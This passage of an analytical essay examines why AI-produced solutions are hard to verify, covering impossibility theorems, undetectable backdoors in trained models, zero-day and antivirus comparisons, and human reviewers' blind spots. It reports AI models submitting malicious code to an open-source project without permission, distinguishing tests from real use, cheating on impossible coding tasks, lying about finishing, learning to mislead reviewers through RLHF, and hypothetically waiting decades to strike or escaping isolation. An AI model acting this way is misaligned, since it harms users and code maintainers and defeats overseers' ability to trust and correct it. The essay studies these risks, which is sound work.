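A checker could reply "don't know" when it is unsure. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves that even a system allowed to do this cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it replies "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

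The proof uses a program whose behaviour depends on the system's own verdicts. If the system is accurate, this program always finishes, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. But the system can't output the verdict that the program finishes without making it false, so it has to abstain. Adding the missing answer to the system does not solve the problem, because the same method then produces a new program that the system cannot classify. The paper extends the result from halting to other behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

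The problem remains when there is a time limit. For any limit of $T$ steps, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish within the limit, but an accurate and trusted system must abstain on that program unless the system itself runs for almost $T$ steps. Letting the system give probabilities doesn't help either. A system that always finishes, and whose answers are always within 0.25 of the true probability, must still abstain on some program that is at least 99% likely to halt.

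The argument depends largely on how strictly human-level reasoning is defined. A system that solved every practical problem in software but failed on one program about itself would not qualify. The person's advantage also comes from assuming that the system is accurate, and their proof is worthless if it is not. The paper acknowledges that a system could fail on these cases and still solve a vast number of interesting ones. For someone choosing an AI to check other programs, a rare "don't know" about a contrived program would matter very little.

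### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a broader claim about AGI, which it defines as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. Its first theorem is that no verifier can check such systems for a safety property, meaning any non-trivial set of acceptable behaviours, and be always right, complete and reasonably fast.

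For systems with unlimited inputs, this is Rice's theorem. For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could check any single fixed machine by exhaustive search, although this may take far too long. Checking that a property holds on *every possible* finite machine is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. People who run an AI in a particular data centre don't need a guarantee that broad. Gumbau Mezquita replies that they cannot know which configuration the AI will turn itself into next. But the building, its power supply and its chips limit the possible configurations to a finite number, so the problem is decidable again, though solving it by brute force would be hopelessly slow.

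The second theorem is about change. Let $\Phi$ be a rule for rewriting programs, so that program $x$ turns itself into program $\Phi(x)$. We want to know for which programs the verdict stays the same:

$$x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}.$$

Suppose the rewriting rule depends only on what a program does, turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and does not turn a program that does nothing into a safe one. Then no program can decide, for every program $x$, whether $x$ keeps its safe or unsafe verdict after rewriting. The theorem counts a program that does nothing as unsafe, as it would be if safety included doing a job. The proof treats keeping the verdict after rewriting as a property of a program's behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it.

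Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers that people can certify a system as permanently safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing. A program that prints 0, then rewrites itself to print 2, then 4, and so on, never stops changing its behaviour, but one short argument shows that every version prints an even number. This is true even if the same rewriting rule would ruin some other program. Like Rice's theorem, Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all starting programs. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that the system may rewrite itself in any way, but concedes that the theorem may not apply if people allow only a small set of changes, though the system would then lose some of its capacity to improve.

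### Planted behaviour in trained models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a different kind of limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest producer of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test can find.

The cryptographic result is weaker than undecidability in some ways. It rules out only tests that finish in a reasonable time, while an undecidable problem has no general solution however long a program runs. It also rests on unproven assumptions, for example that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve these problems, a proof that relied on their difficulty would no longer apply. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger, statistical form of undetectability,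 for which extra computing time would not help.

The 2022 cryptographic result is more worrying than Rice's theorem in one respect. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program might be one nobody would ever want to use. The 2022 result is about models that a producer could actually deliver and that work as well as honestly trained ones, so it is directly relevant to hidden payloads, although it gives no reason to expect them to arise by accident.

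*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, people can remove some planted behaviour without detecting it first. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

### Drugs and physical designs

None of these theorems is about molecules. Pérez-Acle offers three tests for whether the gatekeeper results apply to a system. First, the AI must submit code in a language that can express every possible computation, with no fixed limit on running time. Second, the rule the gatekeeper enforces must concern what the code visibly does. Third, the gatekeeper must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check.

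A drug such as Rentosertib does not meet the first condition, because it is a molecule with a fixed structure and is not written in a programming language. The cryptographic proofs do not apply to it either, since they depend on the mathematics of trained models. They would matter if the AI's solution were itself a trained model, such as one that reads medical scans.

Drug testing has a different and harder problem, which is incomplete knowledge of the human body. A programmer can read every instruction in a program and run it again from the same starting point, but nobody has a complete description of the body, and no two patients are the same. A toxicologist who can't predict a drug's effect on the liver lacks facts about livers that a solution to the halting problem would not supply.

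A chip is an intermediate case. Its circuits are finite, so questions about what they do are decidable in principle, though a chip with $m$ bits of memory can have $2^m$ states. If the chip is a general-purpose processor, people may also want to know what it will do with any software it might run, which brings back the difficulties of checking programs.

### All programs and one program

People who use an AI's solution want to check that particular solution. Undecidability applies to a whole family of cases, so no single yes-or-no question about one program is undecidable. If one program always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them is right about the program in question, although this doesn't help somebody who doesn't know which. To learn that a particular program is safe, people need a reason that applies to it, and the theorems do not rule out finding one.

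Busy beavers show how far case-by-case work can go. These are simple machines that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before halting, and no general method can identify them for every size. To show how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet proved whether about 40 machines with only five states would halt. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that the record holder since 1989, a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the champion. The group didn't need a method that works for every size, but even for machines this small, the proof relied on decades of earlier work.

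The objection has limits even in theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some of those statements are about particular programs, so a program can be safe even though a given system contains no proof that it is. People could adopt stronger axioms, but they would need a reason to trust those axioms. A programmer who wants approval can avoid writing programs whose safety can't be proved in the accepted system.

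In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI always behaves acceptably. They propose starting with a few components already proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve that property. This can produce infinitely many different systems, all covered by the guarantee.

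Many neural networks already meet part of this requirement, because they do a fixed amount of calculation for each input and so always halt. If the input has $L$ bits, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output as the system produces it. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a default that the judge is known to approve, so it can never release an output that the judge rejects.

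Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting the machines in this way gives guarantees only for particular finite systems. That may be enough for someone who wants to use one of those systems. A more serious difficulty, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. This is easy for a rule such as "the output must be a number between 0 and 1", but a judge for new drugs would have to determine whether a molecule will harm the people who take it, and nobody knows how to write that program.

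## How far the comparison with zero-day exploits holds

Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error, but antivirus software still stops many. It works best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. People who compare AI solutions with zero-day exploits worry about unfamiliar attacks, because a solution no person could have found may not resemble anything people have checked before.

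### How antivirus software works

The oldest method is to match files against a list. When analysts at a security company get hold of a malicious program, they make a *signature* for it, such as a characteristic stretch of its code. The company sends the signature to its customers, whose antivirus software looks for it in every file. Matching is fast and rarely raises a false alarm. But analysts can't make a signature until somebody has caught the program, so this method cannot protect the first victims.

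Antivirus software also scores files for suspicious features, such as instructions that change system settings. Designers decide how much weight to give each feature by comparing large collections of past malicious and harmless programs. The software can then catch a program that nobody has seen before, as long as it looks enough like the old malicious ones. Designers also have to choose the score at which the software blocks a file. On a computer with 300,000 harmless files, wrongly blocking one in every 1,000 would mean 300 false alarms, so they have to set a high threshold and let some malicious programs through.

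Some products run a suspicious program in an isolated environment, often a simulated computer, and record what it does. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes researchers studying viruses this way, on a system with no internet connection. This method can detect harmful programs that nobody has seen before, because it tests for behaviour, such as encrypting all the owner's documents. But the record covers only what the program did during that run, and someone must already have decided which behaviour counts as harmful.

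Zero-days often get past rule-based detection, according to *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), but other defences may still catch the attack. A zero-day exploit gives an intruder a new way into a computer, but once inside, the intruder usually does something familiar, such as copying passwords, which software that monitors behaviour may detect. Similarly, a blood test can show that a drug is damaging a patient's liver even if nobody knows how the drug does it. A checker can therefore recognise a danger nobody has seen before if the harm is of a familiar kind and appears during the check.

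Yampolskiy is more worried about harms that nobody has thought to look for. "We can only rule out bugs we find," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He compared an AI model's undiscovered abilities to those of a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head. Someone who didn't know to ask about the talent could talk to the savant for hours without learning of it.

Fridman found it hard to believe that a system could seem fairly harmless yet have hidden abilities far greater than its visible ones. Yampolskiy repeated that people can test only for things they know about, but this does not show how large the hidden abilities are likely to be. The history of medicine gives Yampolskiy's view some support. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed in the late 1950s as a mild sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

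### How long vulnerabilities stay unknown

Two older studies measured how long zero-days last. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec searched records of files from 11 million computers. They looked for files, since recognised as attacks, that had appeared before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of them not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

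Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 exploits from a private group that looked for vulnerabilities and kept them secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that these exploits and their vulnerabilities stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 6% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection over a year.

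The averages differ partly because they measure different things. Bilge and Dumitraș studied attacks on ordinary people's computers. Such attacks leave traces for analysts to find, while the owners of a secret exploit may hardly ever use it. Neither study could include vulnerabilities that nobody had found.

Bilge and Dumitraș's method could also help with AI solutions. It worked because Symantec had kept its records, so the researchers could search them for things that analysts had only recently learned to recognise. If people keep copies of the AI solutions they accept, then whenever somebody discovers a hidden function in one, they could search the others for it.

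Google's security researchers counted 75 zero-days that attackers used in 2024. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026), public records for 2026 contained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026.

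### AI as a finder of vulnerabilities

Some newly recorded vulnerabilities are probably in new code, including code that AI wrote, but others had been there for years before anyone found them, so a doubling in the count does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. *LSRI* gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google project that used AI to find a zero-day in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. The paper also cites research in which language models trained on known vulnerabilities were better at finding complex flaws than conventional tools that analyse code without running it.

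Fixing the flaws takes longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that AI has found. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), when VulnCheck reviewed the ledger, 217 vulnerabilities were marked as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and the ledger may not yet have included every repair. Even so, much free software depends on a few volunteers, who cannot deal with hundreds of reports at once.

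*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) casts doubt on relying on AI to check code that AI has written. A checker can examine only some of the paths a program might take when it runs, and it may miss the exploitable ones because they are rare. The paper also warns that code written today may not withstand the models in use a year from now.

That is a problem for anyone who has to approve a solution once and for all, but less so for people who can check again later, because they can use the newer models too. RAND's average of 6.9 years is probably out of date for widely used software, since people now search it far more. But faster searching helps only if somebody fixes the flaws before an attacker finds them.

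### Comparing the parts

Most parts of the security problem have a rough counterpart for AI solutions. The table uses drugs as the example because they differ most from software.

| Computer security | AI-designed drug | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability nobody has found | An effect nobody has noticed | A vulnerability does no harm until somebody uses it, but a drug's side effect needs no attacker |
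| The signature of a known virus | A chemical feature that has made other molecules toxic | A chemical warning sign is much less specific than a signature |
| A run in an isolated environment | Laboratory tests and trials in patients | A tester can restart a program from the same state, but cannot restart a patient |
| A patch | A recall or a new formulation | A patch can repair copies already in use, but a recall only prevents further use |

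Chemists check new candidate molecules against lists of groups of atoms that have often made molecules toxic. Like signatures, these lists come from past cases, so they are of little help with a new kind of toxicity. They also often raise false alarms, because many common medicines contain at least one of the listed groups.

People usually discover side effects and vulnerabilities in different ways. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000 and a million people take it, it will harm about 1,000 of them, and doctors may notice if the harm is unusual enough. A vulnerability can sit in popular software for years without harming anyone, then affect millions of people in a week once an attacker finds it. For accidental harms, the comparison with zero-days therefore makes AI solutions look somewhat harder to monitor than they are. The exceptions are harms too slow or too widespread to trace easily,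 such as CFC damage to the ozone layer.

Physical products are usually harder to fix than software. Torchbearer Community's blog post *Robust to what?* describes the case of ritonavir, an HIV drug whose molecules unexpectedly began to arrange themselves in a new crystal form that the body could not absorb. The drug's composition had not changed, so comparing its atoms with a list of known hazards would have revealed nothing new. The new form spread until neither of the two plants could make the original. After years of work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the manufacturer switched to a reformulated gel capsule.

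The post cites an estimate that 15–45% of small-molecule drugs on the market may have a more stable form that nobody has found yet. That form may never appear under ordinary manufacturing conditions, so these drugs will not necessarily fail. Ritonavir also differs from a working medicine that does something extra, because its new form stopped the medicine from working properly. But the case shows that people can make a drug successfully for years without knowing something important about it, and that fixing a problem can take a long time even after they learn what is wrong.

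When the weak point is software, a quick patch may be possible. For example, a 2025 paper in *Science* treated a gap in DNA-order screening like a zero-day and reported better detection after a fix (discussed by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*).

### When the maker is the attacker

Most zero-days begin as honest mistakes by programmers, which a stranger then finds and uses. The software company usually wants to repair the flaw, because attacks on its customers are bad for business. It is also well placed to do so, because it has the original code and employs people who understand it.

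With a hidden payload, the producer is the attacker. People cannot expect the producer to tell them honestly whether the solution does anything else, and it would be unwise to let it write the patch. If they don't understand the solution themselves, they may have nobody else to ask. Outsiders may also have less chance of finding a payload than a zero-day. Programmers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so researchers learn where to look, but someone who plants a payload does not have to follow those patterns.

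A better comparison for payloads is a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches its users. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project without permission. AISI discovered this after its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The attempt failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model had done it.

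The institute had disabled safety filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The incident is evidence that a model may try to plant malicious code to reach a goal. It is weaker evidence that models would hide payloads in work people have asked them to do, because the project's maintainers had not asked the model for any code.

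Watching a system is also less informative if it can behave differently during a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI could spend years or decades gathering resources before it did anything openly hostile. If he is right, no practical trial period would be long enough to rule out hostility.

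His argument is difficult to test, because a hostile AI that is waiting and a harmless one would look the same. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, since people might replace it or discover its plans in the meantime. The argument applies to AI systems that keep running and can choose when to act. A drug such as rentosertib acts the same way whether or not the person taking it is in a trial, although some of its effects could take decades to appear.

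The comparison with zero-days is therefore too pessimistic about most accidents and too optimistic about payloads. How much this optimism matters depends on how many solutions contain a payload.

### How many payloads would get through

Suppose people check $N$ solutions, a share $p$ of them contain a harmful payload, and the check misses each payload with probability $\delta$. The number of payloads that get through is, on average,

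$$N \times p \times \delta.$$

If 1% of 10,000 solutions contain a payload and the check misses 1% of payloads, it will catch 99 payloads and miss one on average (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1). If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one payload gets through is about 63%.

The expected number of missed payloads depends as much on $p$ as on the miss rate. If 10% of the solutions contained a payload, the same check would miss ten on average. If only one solution in a million did, the expected number would be 0.0001, so there would be about one chance in 10,000 that any payload got through.

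Nobody knows the value of $p$ for advanced AI. Someone who expects such systems to be hostile might put it close to 1. For a narrow program that only generates molecules, like the one behind rentosertib, there is little reason to think $p$ is far above zero. Two people can therefore agree about how good a check is and still disagree about whether to use a solution that passes it.

People can estimate $p$ from the number of payloads they catch only if they know the miss rate $\delta$, because a check catches $N \times p \times (1-\delta)$ payloads on average. Suppose it examines 10,000 solutions and catches none. If the miss rate really is 1%, people can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.03%, which would mean at most about 0.03 expected misses.

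But suppose the check misses 99% of payloads. Then $p$ could be as high as about 3%, and nearly 300 payloads could have got through, without the check catching any. The record would look the same in both cases, so a clean record is reassuring only if people have good evidence about the miss rate.

Reviewers can estimate how often a check misses accidental faults by trying it on known ones. They can also try it on harmless payloads that people have planted as a test. But a capable AI might produce payloads quite unlike those, so the measured miss rate could be much too low.

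### No second chance

Whether one miss in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what the missed payload does. Security companies can usually tolerate some failures. Yampolskiy agrees that people have run banks and casinos on reasonably secure systems, but he thinks we would get no second chance with superintelligence.

Yampolskiy set out this contrast in a paper on AI failures (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*). The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke. According to the paper, cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds. In a typical security failure, an attacker may steal a small amount of data, and the company can then improve its defences. With a superintelligence, the paper argues, people either have control or they don't, and they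 can't learn from a failure they don't survive. Yampolskiy repeated this view in an interview with the podcast Triggernometry (2026), saying that if such a system makes one mistake, "it could be the last one".

The paper also proposes, as a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail. It supports this with a long list of failures, including picked locks, counterfeit money and prison escapes, but does not prove it, so it is not a theorem in the mathematical sense. For a system that has not failed, the paper's advice is to "just wait longer", so no amount of success could count against the claim. The examples show that security often fails when clever people try to defeat it, but not that it must always fail within the period that matters.

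Yampolskiy gives a more quantitative reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says that even if engineers could make a system 99.9% safe and then keep improving it, it would eventually cause a problem if it made a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. Such a system would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ decisions. To keep the expected number of failures below one, the chance of failure per decision would have to be less than about one in 3.2 × 10¹⁸, which is too low for any test to measure directly.

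The calculation is correct if every decision has its own chance of failing, but failures do not always accumulate this way. A correct program for adding two numbers does not become more likely to be wrong after a billion uses, although the computer running it may break. Most decisions also cannot cause a catastrophe, and people can restrict the ones that could. Yampolskiy thinks nobody could make those restrictions last with a superintelligence. He told The Great Simplification that isolating such a system would delay its escape, but that it would eventually find a way out.

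Yampolskiy often compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break laws that have held in every experiment so far. He has no comparable law for AI. The impossibility theorems do not provide one, because they leave open whether people could make one particular system safe.

But he doesn't need a law of nature to make a reasonable case for caution. If a failure could kill everyone, even a 1% chance of it would be a very good reason not to build the system. He adds that testing may also be dangerous, because a sufficiently capable system could escape before anyone decided whether to release it. That would make checking a solution before use much less helpful.

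Drug makers are in a much better position. They can give a drug to a few dozen people, stop if the volunteers become ill, and try a lower dose or a different molecule. Some people may be seriously harmed, but the drug makers can still learn from the mistake. This works only if the harm appears before too many people are exposed and does not spread by itself. An AI solution that everyone adopted at once, or one that could copy itself, might not meet those conditions even if the AI that produced it was far from superintelligent.

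Yampolskiy supports using narrow AI to cure diseases and argues that people can get most of the benefits they want without building a general superintelligence. But he doubts that anyone can guarantee that what an AI invents when it does new science is harmless. He contrasts this with a flight-booking tool, where a tester can check that the departure date is not later than the date the traveller needs to arrive.

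A new drug is more like new science than a flight booking, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A narrow AI may be much less likely to put a hidden harmful function in the drug, but the drug's accidental effects are still just as hard to find. If AI-designed drugs are acceptable anyway, that is largely because people can recover from the mistakes they miss.

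## What human reviewers miss

People can recover from a mistake only after someone notices it. An expert who reviews the work before anyone uses it often has the first chance to do so. Expert reviewers catch many flaws, but they also miss serious ones, sometimes in short pieces of work they have had years to study.

### Kempe's proof

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before the flaw in it was found.

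Kempe supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country, the map is small enough to need only four colours, so the difficulty is putting it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. A harder case has four neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe turned the red neighbour green, turned any green country touching it red, and so on along the whole chain. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, red is now free. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so he could free a colour by swapping blue and yellow on one side of the chain instead.

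That part of the proof is correct. With five neighbours, though, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each works on its own, but doing both can give the same colour to two countries that share a border. In 1890 the mathematician Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which the method fails.

William Story, an editor of the journal, studied the proof closely enough to publish a note alongside it that dealt with some cases Kempe had left out, but he missed the important flaw. The proof probably survived partly because the theorem is true, so nobody came across a map that contradicted it. (Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer and a development of Kempe's method.) Nothing practical depended on the theorem either, whereas a similar error in a bridge design might have caused visible trouble much sooner.

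Kempe's proof doesn't show how often experts miss errors, because people remember it for how long its error went unnoticed. But his readers had a short argument, plenty of time and an honest author, and most people who check AI solutions can't count on having all three.

### Code written to deceive

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write short C programs that looked clear and innocent but secretly did something the organisers had specified. Scott Craver of Binghamton University started it in 2005, and it ran, with gaps, until 2015. In 2008 the program had to black out part of a picture in a way that let someone recover what was underneath. In 2015, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative co-sponsored the contest, the program had to compare radiation readings from a supposed warhead with a reference, and sometimes report a match when there was none. The judges preferred short, readable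 programs whose misbehaviour would look like an honest mistake if anyone found it.

The winning entries show that short, readable code can contain a hidden payload, but not how often it would get past a reviewer. The judges knew that every entry was dishonest and what it was supposed to do, and nobody measured how many unsuspecting readers would have approved it. Some programmers think ordinary testing and automatic warnings would expose nearly all the entries, while others have looked at winning programs and could not work out what was wrong with them. Both can be right, because running a program can reveal things that reading it does not.

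In March 2024, a backdoor came to light in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for more than two years, and became a co-maintainer. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, had pressed Collin to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing the backdoor, which would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers over the internet.

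Jia Tan had put the payload in parts of the release that people rarely read. By then Jia Tan could also approve changes to the project, so the payload didn't have to get past an independent reviewer. Several Linux distributions included the new version in their test releases.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He also remembered odd errors a testing tool had reported a few weeks earlier, and he traced both problems to XZ Utils. Most companies run stable versions of Linux, which had not yet adopted the new release.

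The case is weak evidence of how well experts read code, because hardly anyone had read this code carefully. People trusted Jia Tan's record instead. They may come to trust an AI's record in the same way, but two years of good work would not rule out a payload in the next release. An engineer noticed a side effect of the payload only by chance, while timing logins.

### How often code reviewers find flaws

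*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) measured how well programmers find honest mistakes. In the experiment, 146 developers reviewed a code change that contained a common kind of vulnerability. Everything they needed to find it was on the screen, but the researchers did not mention security at first. They then revealed that the study was about security and invited anyone who had missed the vulnerability to look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 never did.

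*Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find vulnerabilities. Most of the 150 participants had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Taken literally, reviewers without the instruction found it at most one time in eight. If the figure refers to odds, as it often does in studies of this kind, it could mean a rise from, for example, 20% to 67%. Either way, many reviewers had the skill to find the vulnerability but were not looking for it. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was written for the vulnerabilities in that particular code.

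Reviewers in real projects also handle much larger changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that let one through. The comparison suggests that reviewers are more likely to catch a defect when they take longer and when the change is spread over fewer folders. The two counts do not give a detection rate, because the researchers chose which reviews to collect and could include only defects that somebody eventually found.

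The volume of AI-written code is likely to make these conditions worse. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traces such code through the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 7,000 changes linked to known vulnerabilities. AI wrote mostly routine code, such as tests and the code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the central logic and security settings. People also decided which of the AI's changes to accept, and when they reviewed these changes only superficially, defects lasted longer and spread to more files and projects. The study does not prove that superficial review caused the difference, because it used software to estimate which code was AI-written, and projects with superficial review may have other weaknesses.

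### Work with no agreed test

Experts can usually agree about a vulnerability once someone points it out, because it is a definite thing. They have more trouble agreeing on whether a plan is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They mainly wanted to see whether AI models could judge such proposals, but they first had to find out how far human experts agreed.

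The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals individually, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

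Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when a researcher reported strong confidence, but otherwise agreement was not clearly better than chance. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, where the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another expert would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

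The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Every other model scored within that range, with the lowest at about 41%. The models are not ready to replace the experts here, but the benchmark is too small to rank them reliably.

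Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison with people was unfair, because the researchers had discussed their answers before settling on them and the models had not. One of the creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The short time is a good reason not to treat 53% as the limit of what experts can do, although a reviewer with hundreds of AI proposals to read may not have ten minutes for each.

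More time would probably remove only some of the disagreement, because careful reading can fix a misreading but can't show whether an untried technique would work. Baig and colleagues reviewed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

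The results are very different where research can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had 20 AI models design and interpret experiments on eight fixed research problems, and compared their results with the best attempts by 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing. The two benchmarks test different skills, because choosing a problem is different from solving one. Even so, AI may soon produce excellent research wherever progress can be measured numerically, while people and AIs are still struggling to decide which research is worth doing.

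The 77% figure also measures agreement, and experts can agree on a wrong answer. Those who trained in the same field may share mistaken assumptions, as Kempe's readers may have done. Without a test, a second opinion can expose a careless reading, but it cannot show that both reviewers are right.

### Selecting for approval

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more common. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that this is dangerous when AIs do research that people are bad at judging. Training discourages the errors reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so most of the remaining errors are of kinds reviewers are bad at catching. The paper deliberately sets aside the possibility that an AI is sabotaging the research.

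A made-up example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle. Reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, so nine of each get through, or 18 in total. If training makes the AI's next 100 errors resemble those 18, half of them will be subtle and reviewers will miss 50. After one more round of training, 90 of the 100 will be subtle and reviewers will miss 82.

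The example keeps the number of errors fixed, which is pessimistic. If training replaces obvious errors with correct work, the AI will make fewer errors overall, and no more of them will get through than before. Reviewers would still be wrong to assume that they catch as large a share of the errors as they used to. But we can't tell from the argument alone whether they will miss more errors in total, because that depends on what replaces the obvious ones.

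An experiment suggests that training models on human approval can make reviewers miss more errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard method of this kind, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People accepted about 30% of the wrong programs before this training and about 48% after it. For wrong answers to questions about long texts, the share rose from about 41% to 65%. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. The size of the effect may be different today, since the models are now old and the reviewers had little time.

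Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be hard to catch. AIs make mistakes that people would not, so experienced reviewers may be looking in the wrong places. AIs also produce more work, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. AI errors may also be linked. If ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new system is safe, but all ten rely on the same wrong assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one would. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still be far too confident about the overall conclusion.

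Current models still make plenty of errors that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In similar tests, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases. The researchers accept that many such failures are relatively easy to catch for now, but they worry that this will change as people give AIs work that is harder to check.

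Science has often recovered from errors that experts shared. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded physicists otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues think people cannot rely on the same process to show whether a very advanced AI is safe, because they might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. The argument is much weaker for solutions that people can try on a small scale. If reviewers miss an error in a chip design, the first few chips made may reveal it.

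### Asking for explanations and refusing

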